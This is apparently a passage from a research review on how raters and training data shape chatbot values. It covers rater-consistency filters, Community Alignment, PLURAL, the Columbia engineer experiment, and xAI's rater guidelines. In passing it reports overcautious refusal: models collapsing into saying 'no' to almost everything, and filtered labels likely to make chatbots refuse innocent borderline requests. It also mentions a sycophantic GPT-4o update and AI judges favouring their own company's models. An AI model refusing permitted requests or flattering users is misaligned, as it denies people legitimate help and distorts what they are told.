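For this analysis, the researchers used another measure of inconsistency. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

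inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings

where variance measures how widely the ratings are spread. A ratio near 0 means that the person rated the theme's prompts much alike. A ratio near 1 means that those ratings were no more alike than ratings of unrelated prompts.

The researchers then split the raters at the median ratio. In their conclusion they describe removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but a cut at the median removes about half of the 100 raters. To imitate the small panels that developers often use, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful or not by majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line.

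People in the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than people in the other half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The figure of 18.6% has a similar problem. Compared with using all raters, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when the panels came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The published percentage matches the total of 28, which combines the effects of two opposite filters. On these counts, removing the inconsistent raters changed 11.3% of the labels, which is still a substantial effect for a decision that a developer might regard as routine cleaning.

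More seriously, the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. In an invented example, Dana and Eli each rate five prompts about hacking and five about company finances, arranged here from mildest to worst.

| Rater | Hacking | Company finances | Inconsistency ratio in each theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.03 |
| Eli | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1.1 |

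Dana and Eli both put the prompts in the right order, and each might repeat their ratings exactly tomorrow. Dana judges mainly by subject, while Eli judges by what the user is asking for. A filter based on the ratio would keep Dana and remove Eli.

Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at every level of harm, so someone who notices the difference between a mild and a dangerous request on the same subject should rate them differently. The filter may therefore be more likely to keep people who treat a whole subject as dangerous, which could partly explain why the remaining raters give higher harm ratings. A chatbot trained on the filtered labels would probably refuse more borderline requests, including some innocent ones.

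### Whom the filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues do not report the make-up of the half they removed, but they tested whether personal traits predicted the inconsistency ratio among 97 of the PluriHarms raters. Race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures explained very little, and none was a significant predictor at the 5% threshold. They conclude that inconsistency can't be attributed to "bad annotators" or to particular demographic groups.

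That is reassuring about large differences between groups, but less so about moderate ones. Women's ratios were an estimated 0.044 higher than those of otherwise similar men. This gap could be due to chance, but it is about half the standard deviation among raters, which was about 0.09 after allowing for their traits. If the estimate were exactly right and the ratios followed a bell curve, removing every rater above the median would remove about 59% of women and 41% of men. The estimate for Black raters is even less certain because it rests on fewer than a hundred people, all in the United States, so the study could easily miss a difference that would matter to a developer.

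The ratio varied much more between prompt themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008). Some of this difference probably reflects how widely the prompts in each theme ranged in harm, but it still weakens the case for removing all of a person's ratings. A nurse, for example, may have settled views about medicines but only guess about nuclear reactors. Removing the nurse would discard the informed ratings along with the guesses.

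People who find the questions unfamiliar may also be less consistent, but they don't necessarily deserve less of a say. About 10% of PRISM's participants knew nothing about language models before they took part. If a filter removed such people, the remaining raters might be more consistent only because they had already formed opinions about AI. Coyne distinguishes between raters who supply expert evidence and raters who speak for the public, and whether the filter is an improvement depends on which role the raters have.

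Unlike the hostile users of BlenderBot 3, inconsistent raters need not be trying to mislead anyone.

### Excluding, down-weighting or redesigning

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend handling inconsistent answers according to their cause rather than removing them all. They suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, because there is no opinion to recover. For measurement artifacts, developers should repair the form or screen the raters. For constructed preferences, they should ask a better question and use the existing answers cautiously, since those answers still contain some information about what the person cares about. Developers should train on genuine preferences with methods that preserve disagreement between people.

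This advice is mostly about individual responses, whereas the PluriHarms filter removed whole raters. A developer who followed the advice would first have to find out why a rater had been inconsistent, and the inconsistency ratio doesn't show that.

Giving inconsistent raters less weight is less drastic than removing them, but it can still reduce a minority's influence. Suppose 30 of 100 raters call an answer harmful, and the developer halves their weight because they were less consistent on other questions. Their share of the total weight falls from 30% to about 18%. If unfamiliar wording caused their inconsistency, they lose influence because of a fault in the questions.

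Redesigning the question avoids losing these raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option, concrete examples in place of words like "helpful", and separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. A person who found the reply about Kanye West balanced but evasive could then record both opinions. Kirk and colleagues offer a simpler precaution that discards doubtful comparisons but keeps the raters, which is to count two answers as tied when their scores differ by less than 5 to 10 points.

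A developer could also measure consistency directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The repeats would show whether Eli contradicts himself or only makes finer distinctions than Dana, and whether removing people who do contradict themselves still moves the labels towards "harmful". Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

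## Community Alignment: representative raters, similar answers

Even perfectly consistent raters can choose only among the answers they see. Researchers at Meta studied this limit in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), first published in 2025 and revised in February 2026. They give the example of people telling a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some want a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one about giving themselves time to heal. If every candidate response is secular, religious raters have to pick a secular one, and the preference data will record that they liked it, no matter how many religious raters are recruited.

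### Two scales of values

To find out how often this happens, the researchers compared people's preferences with models' answers on two scales. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

| Scale | Low end (scored 0) | High end (scored 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride | Reason, individual autonomy, acceptance of social change |
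| Survival to self-expression | Economic and physical security, low trust in outsiders | Environmental protection, tolerance, a say in public decisions |

The researchers chose 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B write several answers to each prompt, then picked three by hand, one for each end of a scale and a balanced one scored 0.5. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two scales above, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism. For "Help me talk to my mom", the traditional answer recommended obedience and gratitude, while the secular-rational one treated the conversation as a problem to analyse. For a budgeting question, the survival answer recommended an emergency fund, and the self-expression answer recommended spending on creative passions.

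The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and, for each, chose among the three hand-picked answers and Llama's default answer. A person's position on a scale was the average score of the answers they chose.

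The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models from several companies, 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. In English, nearly all the models averaged on the secular-rational and self-expression side. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For instance, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model stressed inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access and time savings in Hindi.

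### What the figure of 41% measures

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preferences. To calculate this, they took the lowest model score on each of the two scales and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the minimums were 0.55 and 0.60, they would count someone who scored 0.70 and 0.65 but not someone who scored 0.90 and 0.50.

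The calculation leaves out every case in which a person chose Llama's default answer, so it doesn't show that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. The researchers excluded these cases because the default answer usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, so people often had two answers of that kind to choose from and only one of the opposite kind. When the researchers included these cases, the scores moved towards self-expression, although many people in every country remained on the survival side.

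The exclusion also makes each person's average very noisy. A typical American saw about seven prompts on each scale, and only about three choices on each remain once the default answers are removed. If everyone had picked at random among the three hand-picked answers, and the models' minimums were exactly 0.5 on both scales, about 40% of people would still have counted as covered. The 41% figure is therefore weak evidence that people differ in their values. The evidence would be stronger if the same person leaned the same way from one prompt to the next.

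The similarity of the models' answers is better established, but it isn't always a fault. One of the 60 prompts is about how mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, came to be in human cells. The secular-rational answer is that early cells engulfed bacteria, while the traditional answer credits "the divine hand". A chatbot that never gives the traditional answer is being accurate, but accuracy is no reason to leave religion out when someone asks for comfort after a death.

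### Why drawing more answers adds little variety

Developers usually generate candidate responses independently, by giving a model the same prompt several times. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random, but they can still express the same values. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, all four replies began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably widen the range of values either.

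Averaged across the models, a set of four independent answers included at least one traditional answer for only 15% of prompts, and at least one survival answer for 30%. A model that gave a traditional answer 4% of the time would produce about the same 15% figure, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. At that rate, a developer would need 23 answers per prompt to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, and few raters could compare 23 answers carefully. Using 21 different models doesn't help if they all favor the same values, because a second model's answer is then no more likely to be traditional than another answer from the first.

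The study did not identify the cause of this similarity, but earlier human feedback may have contributed. If earlier raters mostly preferred secular answers, training with a weak penalty could have nearly eliminated the alternatives, as it did with tea in the coffee example. Models trained that way now write the candidate responses for new datasets, so new raters can rarely choose the kinds of answers that earlier training removed.

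The models can still write such answers when asked. To get them, the researchers requested all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model can then take its earlier answers into account as it writes the next one. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither. In reply to the procrastinating user, GPT-4o now gave one answer about the value of conversation for its own sake and another that suggested spending five minutes on the task.

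### Retraining with more varied answers

To test whether this variety helps a model learn, Zhang and colleagues took about 6,000 opening messages from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate responses: independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers that Llama generated together. GPT-4o then simulated a rater with a single fixed value, such as tradition, by always choosing the answer closest to that value.

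The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards each of the four values. They tried four methods: putting ten preferred answers into the prompt without any training, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that the Munich team also tried. GPT-4o then judged whether the steered model's answer or the original model's was closer to the chosen value. The table shows how often it picked the steered model's answer, averaged over the two models and four values. A result of 50% means that nothing changed.

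| Method | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Varied answers from one model gave better results than independent answers from 21 models in 31 of the 32 comparisons. They even helped with self-expression, which the models already favoured. With DPO, the smaller model's result for that value was 96% with the varied answers, up from 63% with the 21 models' answers. A model learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, so it learns little about self-expression if every answer expresses it equally.

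The GRPO comparison is less fair than the others because the researchers often trained models on the independent answers with a stronger penalty (a higher β), which limited how much those models could learn. They did this because the models tended to collapse into refusals, with some responding "no" to almost everything. With DPO, the penalty was the same for all three sets of answers, and the advantage of varied answers was just as clear.

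GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results. On the hand-picked answers, it had matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the scale and language. On a sample of PRISM answers, it had matched them 78% to 86% of the time. GPT-4o's labeling errors matter less here than they would in an opinion poll, because the experiment tests whether a model can learn a consistent rater's preferences, even if that rater sometimes misjudges what counts as traditional.

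But a response can match a value without being useful. When asked how to make a small sustainable garden, a 70-billion-parameter model steered towards self-expression recommended a community garden with workshops on food security and environmental justice. GPT-4o could reasonably score that answer highly for self-expression, but it would disappoint someone who wanted to know about compost. The experiment also gave each model a single rater with fixed values. If a developer trained one model on a mixed population, the majority's answer could still crowd out the others, even with varied candidate responses.

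### The released dataset

Community Alignment, the dataset that Meta released, uses varied answers throughout. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English, from raters in the same five countries. Raters chose among three varied answers and a default one for the opening message of each conversation, then among four varied answers for each later message. Their instructions were to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

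The dataset is useful for studying disagreement. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. The typical rater held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can look for stable differences between individuals.

The 3,603 raters were separate from the 15,000 survey participants and much less representative. They were paid workers who needed some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read their explanations. In the Indian group, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. Most raters in every country had a degree. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. To compensate, the researchers identified a subset of 2,215 raters that roughly matches each country by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

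Community Alignment also removed more than 350 raters for repeatedly failing quality checks. In one check, only one of the four answers was relevant to the request. This is a safer filter than measuring agreement, because a person with unusual opinions could pass as easily as anyone else. Auditors also graded the raters' written explanations, which could count against thoughtful people who write poor English.

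### More variety and the risk of harm

Zhang and colleagues do not report testing whether more varied answers make a chatbot less safe. Their 60 survey prompts were mostly harmless, and they told the model that generated the dataset's shared prompts to avoid politics, hate speech, misinformation, and physical and mental health. Raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but the shared prompts, which many people rated, provide little evidence of what limits the public would set on dangerous requests.

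The risk is plausible because the description of survival values that the researchers gave GPT-4o includes low trust and tolerance, so a model that learns to favour those values might also learn hostility to outsiders. The researchers do not recommend releasing models trained to express a single value. Asking for varied answers could also show raters a harmful answer that the model would otherwise have withheld, and some would choose it.

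But variety could also make training safer. In many comparisons in Anthropic's red-teaming data, both answers were bad. If a developer asked for four answers that differed in caution, raters would be more likely to see a good refusal. A developer could measure both effects by training one model on independent answers and another on varied ones, then comparing how often each refuses dangerous and innocent requests.

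### PLURAL: survey answers in place of ratings

Even a dataset as large as Community Alignment covers only five countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, avoid recruiting raters altogether. They start from the Integrated Values Survey, for which interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, mostly face to face. The researchers turned the answers into preference data in four steps:

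1. They sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people should behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts and personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services.
2. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the national population by sex, age and education.
3. They gave an AI model each person's background and answers to a group of questions. The model wrote five situations in which that person might ask for advice, each with an answer the person would presumably prefer and one they would presumably reject.
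4. An AI model expanded both answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply.

In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred answer advises against it. The survey respondent behind this example never saw either answer. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 comparisons in total, although multiplying 2,000 people by 41 groups and five situations gives 410,000.

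| | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,603 paid raters | 2,000 survey respondents |
| Countries | 5 | 20, with survey data for 92 |
| What they did | Chose among four chatbot answers | Answered questions about their values |
| Matched to the population by | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset | Sex, age and education |
| Languages of the data | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | English |

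PLURAL includes people whom online platforms rarely reach, such as Zimbabweans and older people without internet access. It also avoids similar candidate responses, because the two answers in each pair take opposite sides by design.

The main drawback of using survey answers is that they aren't direct evidence of what people want from a chatbot. Values expressed in a survey may not carry over to everyday requests, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that they don't. Countries differ clearly on their two scales in the World Values Survey, but preferences for chatbot answers were distributed similarly in all five countries. The researchers suspect this was because their prompts were everyday ones. PLURAL's prompts are mostly moral dilemmas, where national differences may be larger. Survey respondents also can't point out that a chatbot's answer is wrong, patronising or too long, so PLURAL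 is of little use for finding those problems.

An AI model's guesses about a person could also be stereotypes. Agarwal and colleagues read 50 of the comparisons and judged that 98% were faithful to the person's survey answers, but they also found mistakes, including a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The survey answers did help. With equal amounts of training data for India, PLURAL reduced a model's error by 18%, while data based on invented Indian characters reduced it by 7%.

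### How well PLURAL's models matched their countries

To measure that error, Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. An AI judge scored the models' answers to 900 dilemmas on nine cultural traits, such as competitiveness and respect for hierarchy. The researchers compared the scores with each country's results in GLOBE, an older survey of middle managers. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by 16% (Japan) to 28% (India).

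Large errors remained. India's model was still 0.94 points from India's profile on a seven-point scale, while the five countries' profiles were only 0.49 points apart on average. The five models also differed from one another only 18% as much as the countries did, so much of the improvement may have come from a shared shift that brought every model nearer to all five countries. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles would show how much of the improvement was specific to one country. Supervised fine-tuning preserved up to 30% of the differences between countries, more than DPO did, so the training method was at least partly responsible for the loss.

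People could nevertheless recognise some of the differences. The researchers asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. The estimated probability of choosing the PLURAL model's answer over the original model's was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the probability was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil. This comparison gives PLURAL an advantage, because Community Alignment's raters expressed their own preferences rather than trying to speak for their country.

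An answer can also be typical of a country without being what its people want. One Japanese participant wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A chatbot that gave every Japanese user the typical Japanese answer would disappoint people like this participant. The researchers asked participants which answer fitted their own values, but left those replies out of the analysis because the sample was too small to represent a country.

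PLURAL also has no safety filter. If a survey respondent considered bribery justifiable or thought men had more right to a job than women, the data include answers that defend those views. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide what to do about these answers. A developer using the same process could leave out the questions on bribery and keep the rest of each person's answers. Leaving out the questions on women's right to work would make the chatbot less representative of countries where many people think men have more right to a job, but many developers would accept that. The starting model's earlier safety training may have limited the effect of such answers, since the trained models' scores on gender equality hardly changed.

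## The Columbia experiment: engineers' backgrounds and their errors

Engineers choose a model's training data and how to process it, so their backgrounds could affect the model even if its raters matched the public perfectly. Many people therefore expect a more diverse team to build a less biased system. Researchers at Columbia University tested this in 2019, using algorithms that predict maths scores rather than chatbots. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports that the training data mattered far more than who wrote the code, but that engineers from the same group tended to make the same mistakes.

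### How the experiment worked

About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's scores on a maths test from the biographical details in a job application. Roughly four-fifths were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Of the bootcamp participants, 31% had worked as software engineers at well-known companies.

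The training data came from an international survey of adults' skills run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Some engineers received a representative sample and others a skewed one. In the plan they registered in 2019, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua described the skewed sample as a "dataset of convenience" of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. If such a sample contains few women with high scores, an algorithm that fits it well will underestimate women's scores in general.

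The algorithms then made 8.2 million predictions for 20,000 other people, whose real scores the researchers knew. The engineers had a reason to correct for the skew because their grades and bonuses depended on accuracy for this representative population. The researchers also changed some people's recorded gender, and nothing else, to see how much gender affected the predictions.

A computer assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

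| Training data | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias |
| Skewed | A simple reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly because the predictions varied less, not because they were less biased |
| Skewed | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting skewed samples | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those with only the reminder |

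About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' own effort. Those with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives, probably because an extra hour of work improved their results more.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased code. The evidence is better about women, who made up 29% of the engineers, than about Black and Latino engineers, who made up about 5%, or some 20 people. That left about five in each condition. The conference summary gives no margins of error for these comparisons, so modest differences remain possible.

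The engineers' errors were nevertheless correlated within demographic groups, especially by gender. If one man's algorithm overestimated a person, another man's was more likely to do so too. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's, because hers were equally accurate but wrong about different people. This does not show that women are less biased. The technology news site VentureBeat first reported that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected its headline and article.

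### Equal bias, different mistakes

In this experiment, bias is a tendency to err in one direction, such as underestimating women. Correlation measures whether two engineers err about the same people. Suppose two algorithms both underestimate women by 5 points on average. For one woman, the first prediction is 15 points too low and the second is 5 points too high. Their average is 5 points too low, because averaging cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared bias.

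The size of this benefit depends on the correlation. Suppose that each of n engineers' errors has a variance of s² around the shared bias, and that the correlation between any two engineers' errors is c. The variance of their average prediction is then

s² × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

The formula comes from adding up the errors. Each engineer contributes s² to the variance of the total, and each pair contributes 2cs². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the variance of the total is ns² + n(n − 1)cs². Dividing the total by n to get an average divides its variance by n².

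For ten engineers, the variance is 0.37s² if the correlation is 0.3 and 0.19s² if it is 0.1. These correlations are illustrative, not measurements from the experiment. Lowering the correlation can reduce the variance more than hiring more people with the same blind spots. At a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand engineers would have a variance of about 0.30s², which is higher than for ten engineers at 0.1.

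The make-up of the team affects the calculation through c. The next table uses assumed correlations of 0.3 between engineers of the same gender and zero between a man and a woman.

| Team of ten | Variance of the average prediction |
|---|---|
| Ten men, or ten women | 0.37s² |
| Nine men and one woman | 0.32s² |
| Seven men and three women | 0.24s² |
| Five men and five women | 0.22s² |

A team of ten women does no better than a team of ten men, because the gain comes from mixing men and women. A team gets most of that gain well before it is evenly balanced. But if the skewed data led every engineer to underestimate women by 5 points, every team would too, whatever its mix.

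A mixed team therefore helps only if someone combines its members' work. If a manager picks one engineer's algorithm, the variance is s² no matter who else is on the team.

### From maths scores to chatbots

The experiment gave engineers little chance to use what they knew from their own lives. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021), a paper on where diversity might matter in building AI, points out that the engineers worked alone on a task others had defined. The researchers had already chosen the measure of success and the variables, and had disguised the variables' names. The paper acknowledges that many real engineers work under similar constraints.

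It contrasts this with a healthcare algorithm that measured patients' medical needs by their past costs. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Someone familiar with that problem might have objected to the choice of measure, but the Columbia engineers had no such choice to object to.

The engineers also had no colleagues to persuade. People in homogeneous groups often keep information to themselves because they assume everyone already has it, and they feel more pressure to agree. A mixed group can reduce both problems. In studies of real teams, however, the effect of social diversity on performance ranges from positive to slightly negative. According to the paper, the benefit should be greater on complex tasks and in teams that share power fairly equally.

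Chatbot developers build one chatbot rather than averaging ten. Engineers influence it mainly by writing instructions for raters, screening raters and choosing tests, and each of these decisions affects the whole model. If engineers wrongly tell raters that a dialect is abusive, a thousand raters who follow the instructions will all make the same error. Screening raters for agreement with researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could also make the raters' errors more alike.

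Review by colleagues is the nearest equivalent to averaging. Suppose two people check a set of instructions and each misses 20% of the faults. If their oversights are unrelated, 4% of the faults will get past both of them. That share rises to 5.6% if their oversights have a correlation of 0.1, and to 8.8% if the correlation is 0.3. These figures assume that one person's objection is enough to get a fault corrected. Even a varied group of reviewers can't help if managers overrule them, as OpenAI's managers did with the testers who had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

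Changing the whole engineering team may also make less difference than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions:

| Set of models | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard | 42% | 13% |

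Two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more in the first set and 7 in the second, after adjusting for accuracy and, in the second set, for the models' design. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The study didn't look at who worked on each model, so the shared errors could come from rival companies hiring similar people. They could also come from similar training data and methods, in which case hiring different engineers would not remove them.

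Shared errors are a particular problem when developers replace human raters with AI judges. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

### What members of AI teams reported

Interviews can cover the discussions that the Columbia experiment left out. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on interviews and questionnaires from 25 people working on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One project translated sign language. A participant said that having a deaf colleague "completely changed the way we worked", and another said it made the team rethink its assumptions about how people would use the system.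 Another participant described expanding a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had failed to represent them.

Participants said diverse teams notice bias earlier, have more empathy for users and make fairer decisions. These are perceptions, and the researchers did not compare the finished systems with ones built by less diverse teams. The sign-language example is persuasive because the colleague's knowledge was directly relevant to the product, though the team might have learned the same things by consulting deaf users.

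None of the participants reported conflict or other drawbacks of diversity, though earlier studies of software teams had found them. The researchers acknowledge that they knew who the participants were, so people may have given socially acceptable answers. The interviews also focused on how diversity helps to reduce bias, which could have steered people towards its benefits.

A second paper, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), by de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, lists a homogeneous team among six warning signs of bias. It should not count as independent confirmation, because it evidently uses the same interviews, along with internal online discussions and documents. The number of participants, their backgrounds, the projects and the interview dates all match.

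Four of the other warning signs are technical: oversimplified settings, unbalanced data, unsuitable measures of success and unsystematic testing. One participant described a system trained on images of people against a plain background that contrasted with their skin and clothes. It could not recognise people in a crowded shopping mall. The same participant warned that a model can be 90% accurate overall and still get an entire category wrong. Any team can use a checklist to look for such faults, whatever its members' backgrounds. A colleague's personal experience seems most likely to help with the sixth sign, forgetting how varied users are.

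### Company, country and language

Researchers can also look for makers' influence by comparing finished models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then read its description and rated how the writer felt about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude, for instance, rated its own description of Edward Snowden as neutral. This method is closer to ordinary use than an opinion poll, but the score could depend on how the model judges descriptions as well as on what it wrote.

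The researchers labelled each figure with political positions and compared the average scores. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, so the results fit the reputations of Google and xAI but not those of the other companies. The study did not measure the opinions of anyone who worked on the models, so it can't show that the models' leanings came from their creators.

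The contrast was sharper between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more highly, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. These two groups of models differ in company, country and language.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
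|---|---|---|
| One model in two languages | Company and country | Language |
| Gemini and Grok, both in English | Country and language | Company |
| Chinese models in Chinese, American models in English | None of the three | Company, country and language |

Even the comparison between Gemini and Grok can't isolate the engineers' influence, because each company also has its own training data, raters and instructions. A country's influence is even harder to isolate, because every company in the study belongs to only one country. The averages for Arabic countries, which differed most from the rest, come from just two models. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, because most developers had disclosed too little.

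Later research shows that a model's answers can differ by language even when its engineers are the same. Waight (2026) found material from Chinese state-coordinated media in models' training data. Further pretraining on such material made an open model more positive about China's political institutions and leaders. Commercial models also answered questions about these institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. A model built in any country could pick up this slant from the text available in a language, whatever its developers believed.

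### xAI's instructions to its raters

xAI provides a more direct example of a company's outlook entering the feedback. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a report from February 2025, drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. The company told its raters, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers.

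The training document also included graded sample answers. When asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, Grok said yes, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. The document listed this as a violation because the answer should have been "a hard yes". A rater who agreed with Grok's answer would still have had to mark it down. Other guidance was less one-sided. Grok was supposed to be unbiased and not impose opinions, but also to avoid claiming that both sides have merit when they don't.

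Four workers thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one of them believed xAI's training process for raters was meant to filter out people with left-leaning views. Another worker called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to Business Insider's requests for comment. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and that xAI had designed it to pursue "maximum truth".

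The documents show what xAI wanted, but not how much the ratings changed Grok. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes The New York Times, which put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, where xAI had objected to "woke" answers. The test could not separate the effect of the ratings from that of xAI's other changes.

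Some of those changes don't involve raters. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI traced undesired replies from Grok on July 8 to a few lines in the chatbot's standing instructions. One was an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". A developer can add or delete such a line without collecting new ratings or retraining the model.

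## Public consultations: who writes a chatbot's rules

Developers can give written rules to human raters or have AI systems apply the rules in the raters' place. When AI systems apply them, a single sentence can determine the result of thousands of comparisons. Yet developers often don't make clear who chose a chatbot's objectives, according to Chalkidis, and they seldom explain which objective takes priority when two conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people what the rules should be.

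### How written rules become feedback

Anthropic calls its method Constitutional AI, after the "constitution", its list of written principles. The feedback part works like this:

1. The developer writes principles, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive."
2. A chatbot gives two responses to a prompt from a prepared collection.
3. A grader model reads both responses and picks the one that better fits a principle.
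4. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, then trains the chatbot to score highly, as in RLHF.

Raters keep some influence. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, people still supplied the helpfulness data, and the principles governed harmlessness. A grader may also have learned from earlier human feedback how to interpret a word like "threatening".

### Rules from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution for its Claude chatbots. In a 2023 blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. It therefore worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to train one model on rules from the public and another on the staff's rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in a paper with the same title as the blog post.

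A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its demographic data did not let the researchers match by race. The researchers also admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this screening produced confused and irrelevant statements. The sample probably represented Americans interested in AI better than the whole public. Huang and colleagues expected little bias from the screening because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but many people who have heard of ChatGPT don't read about it or discuss it.

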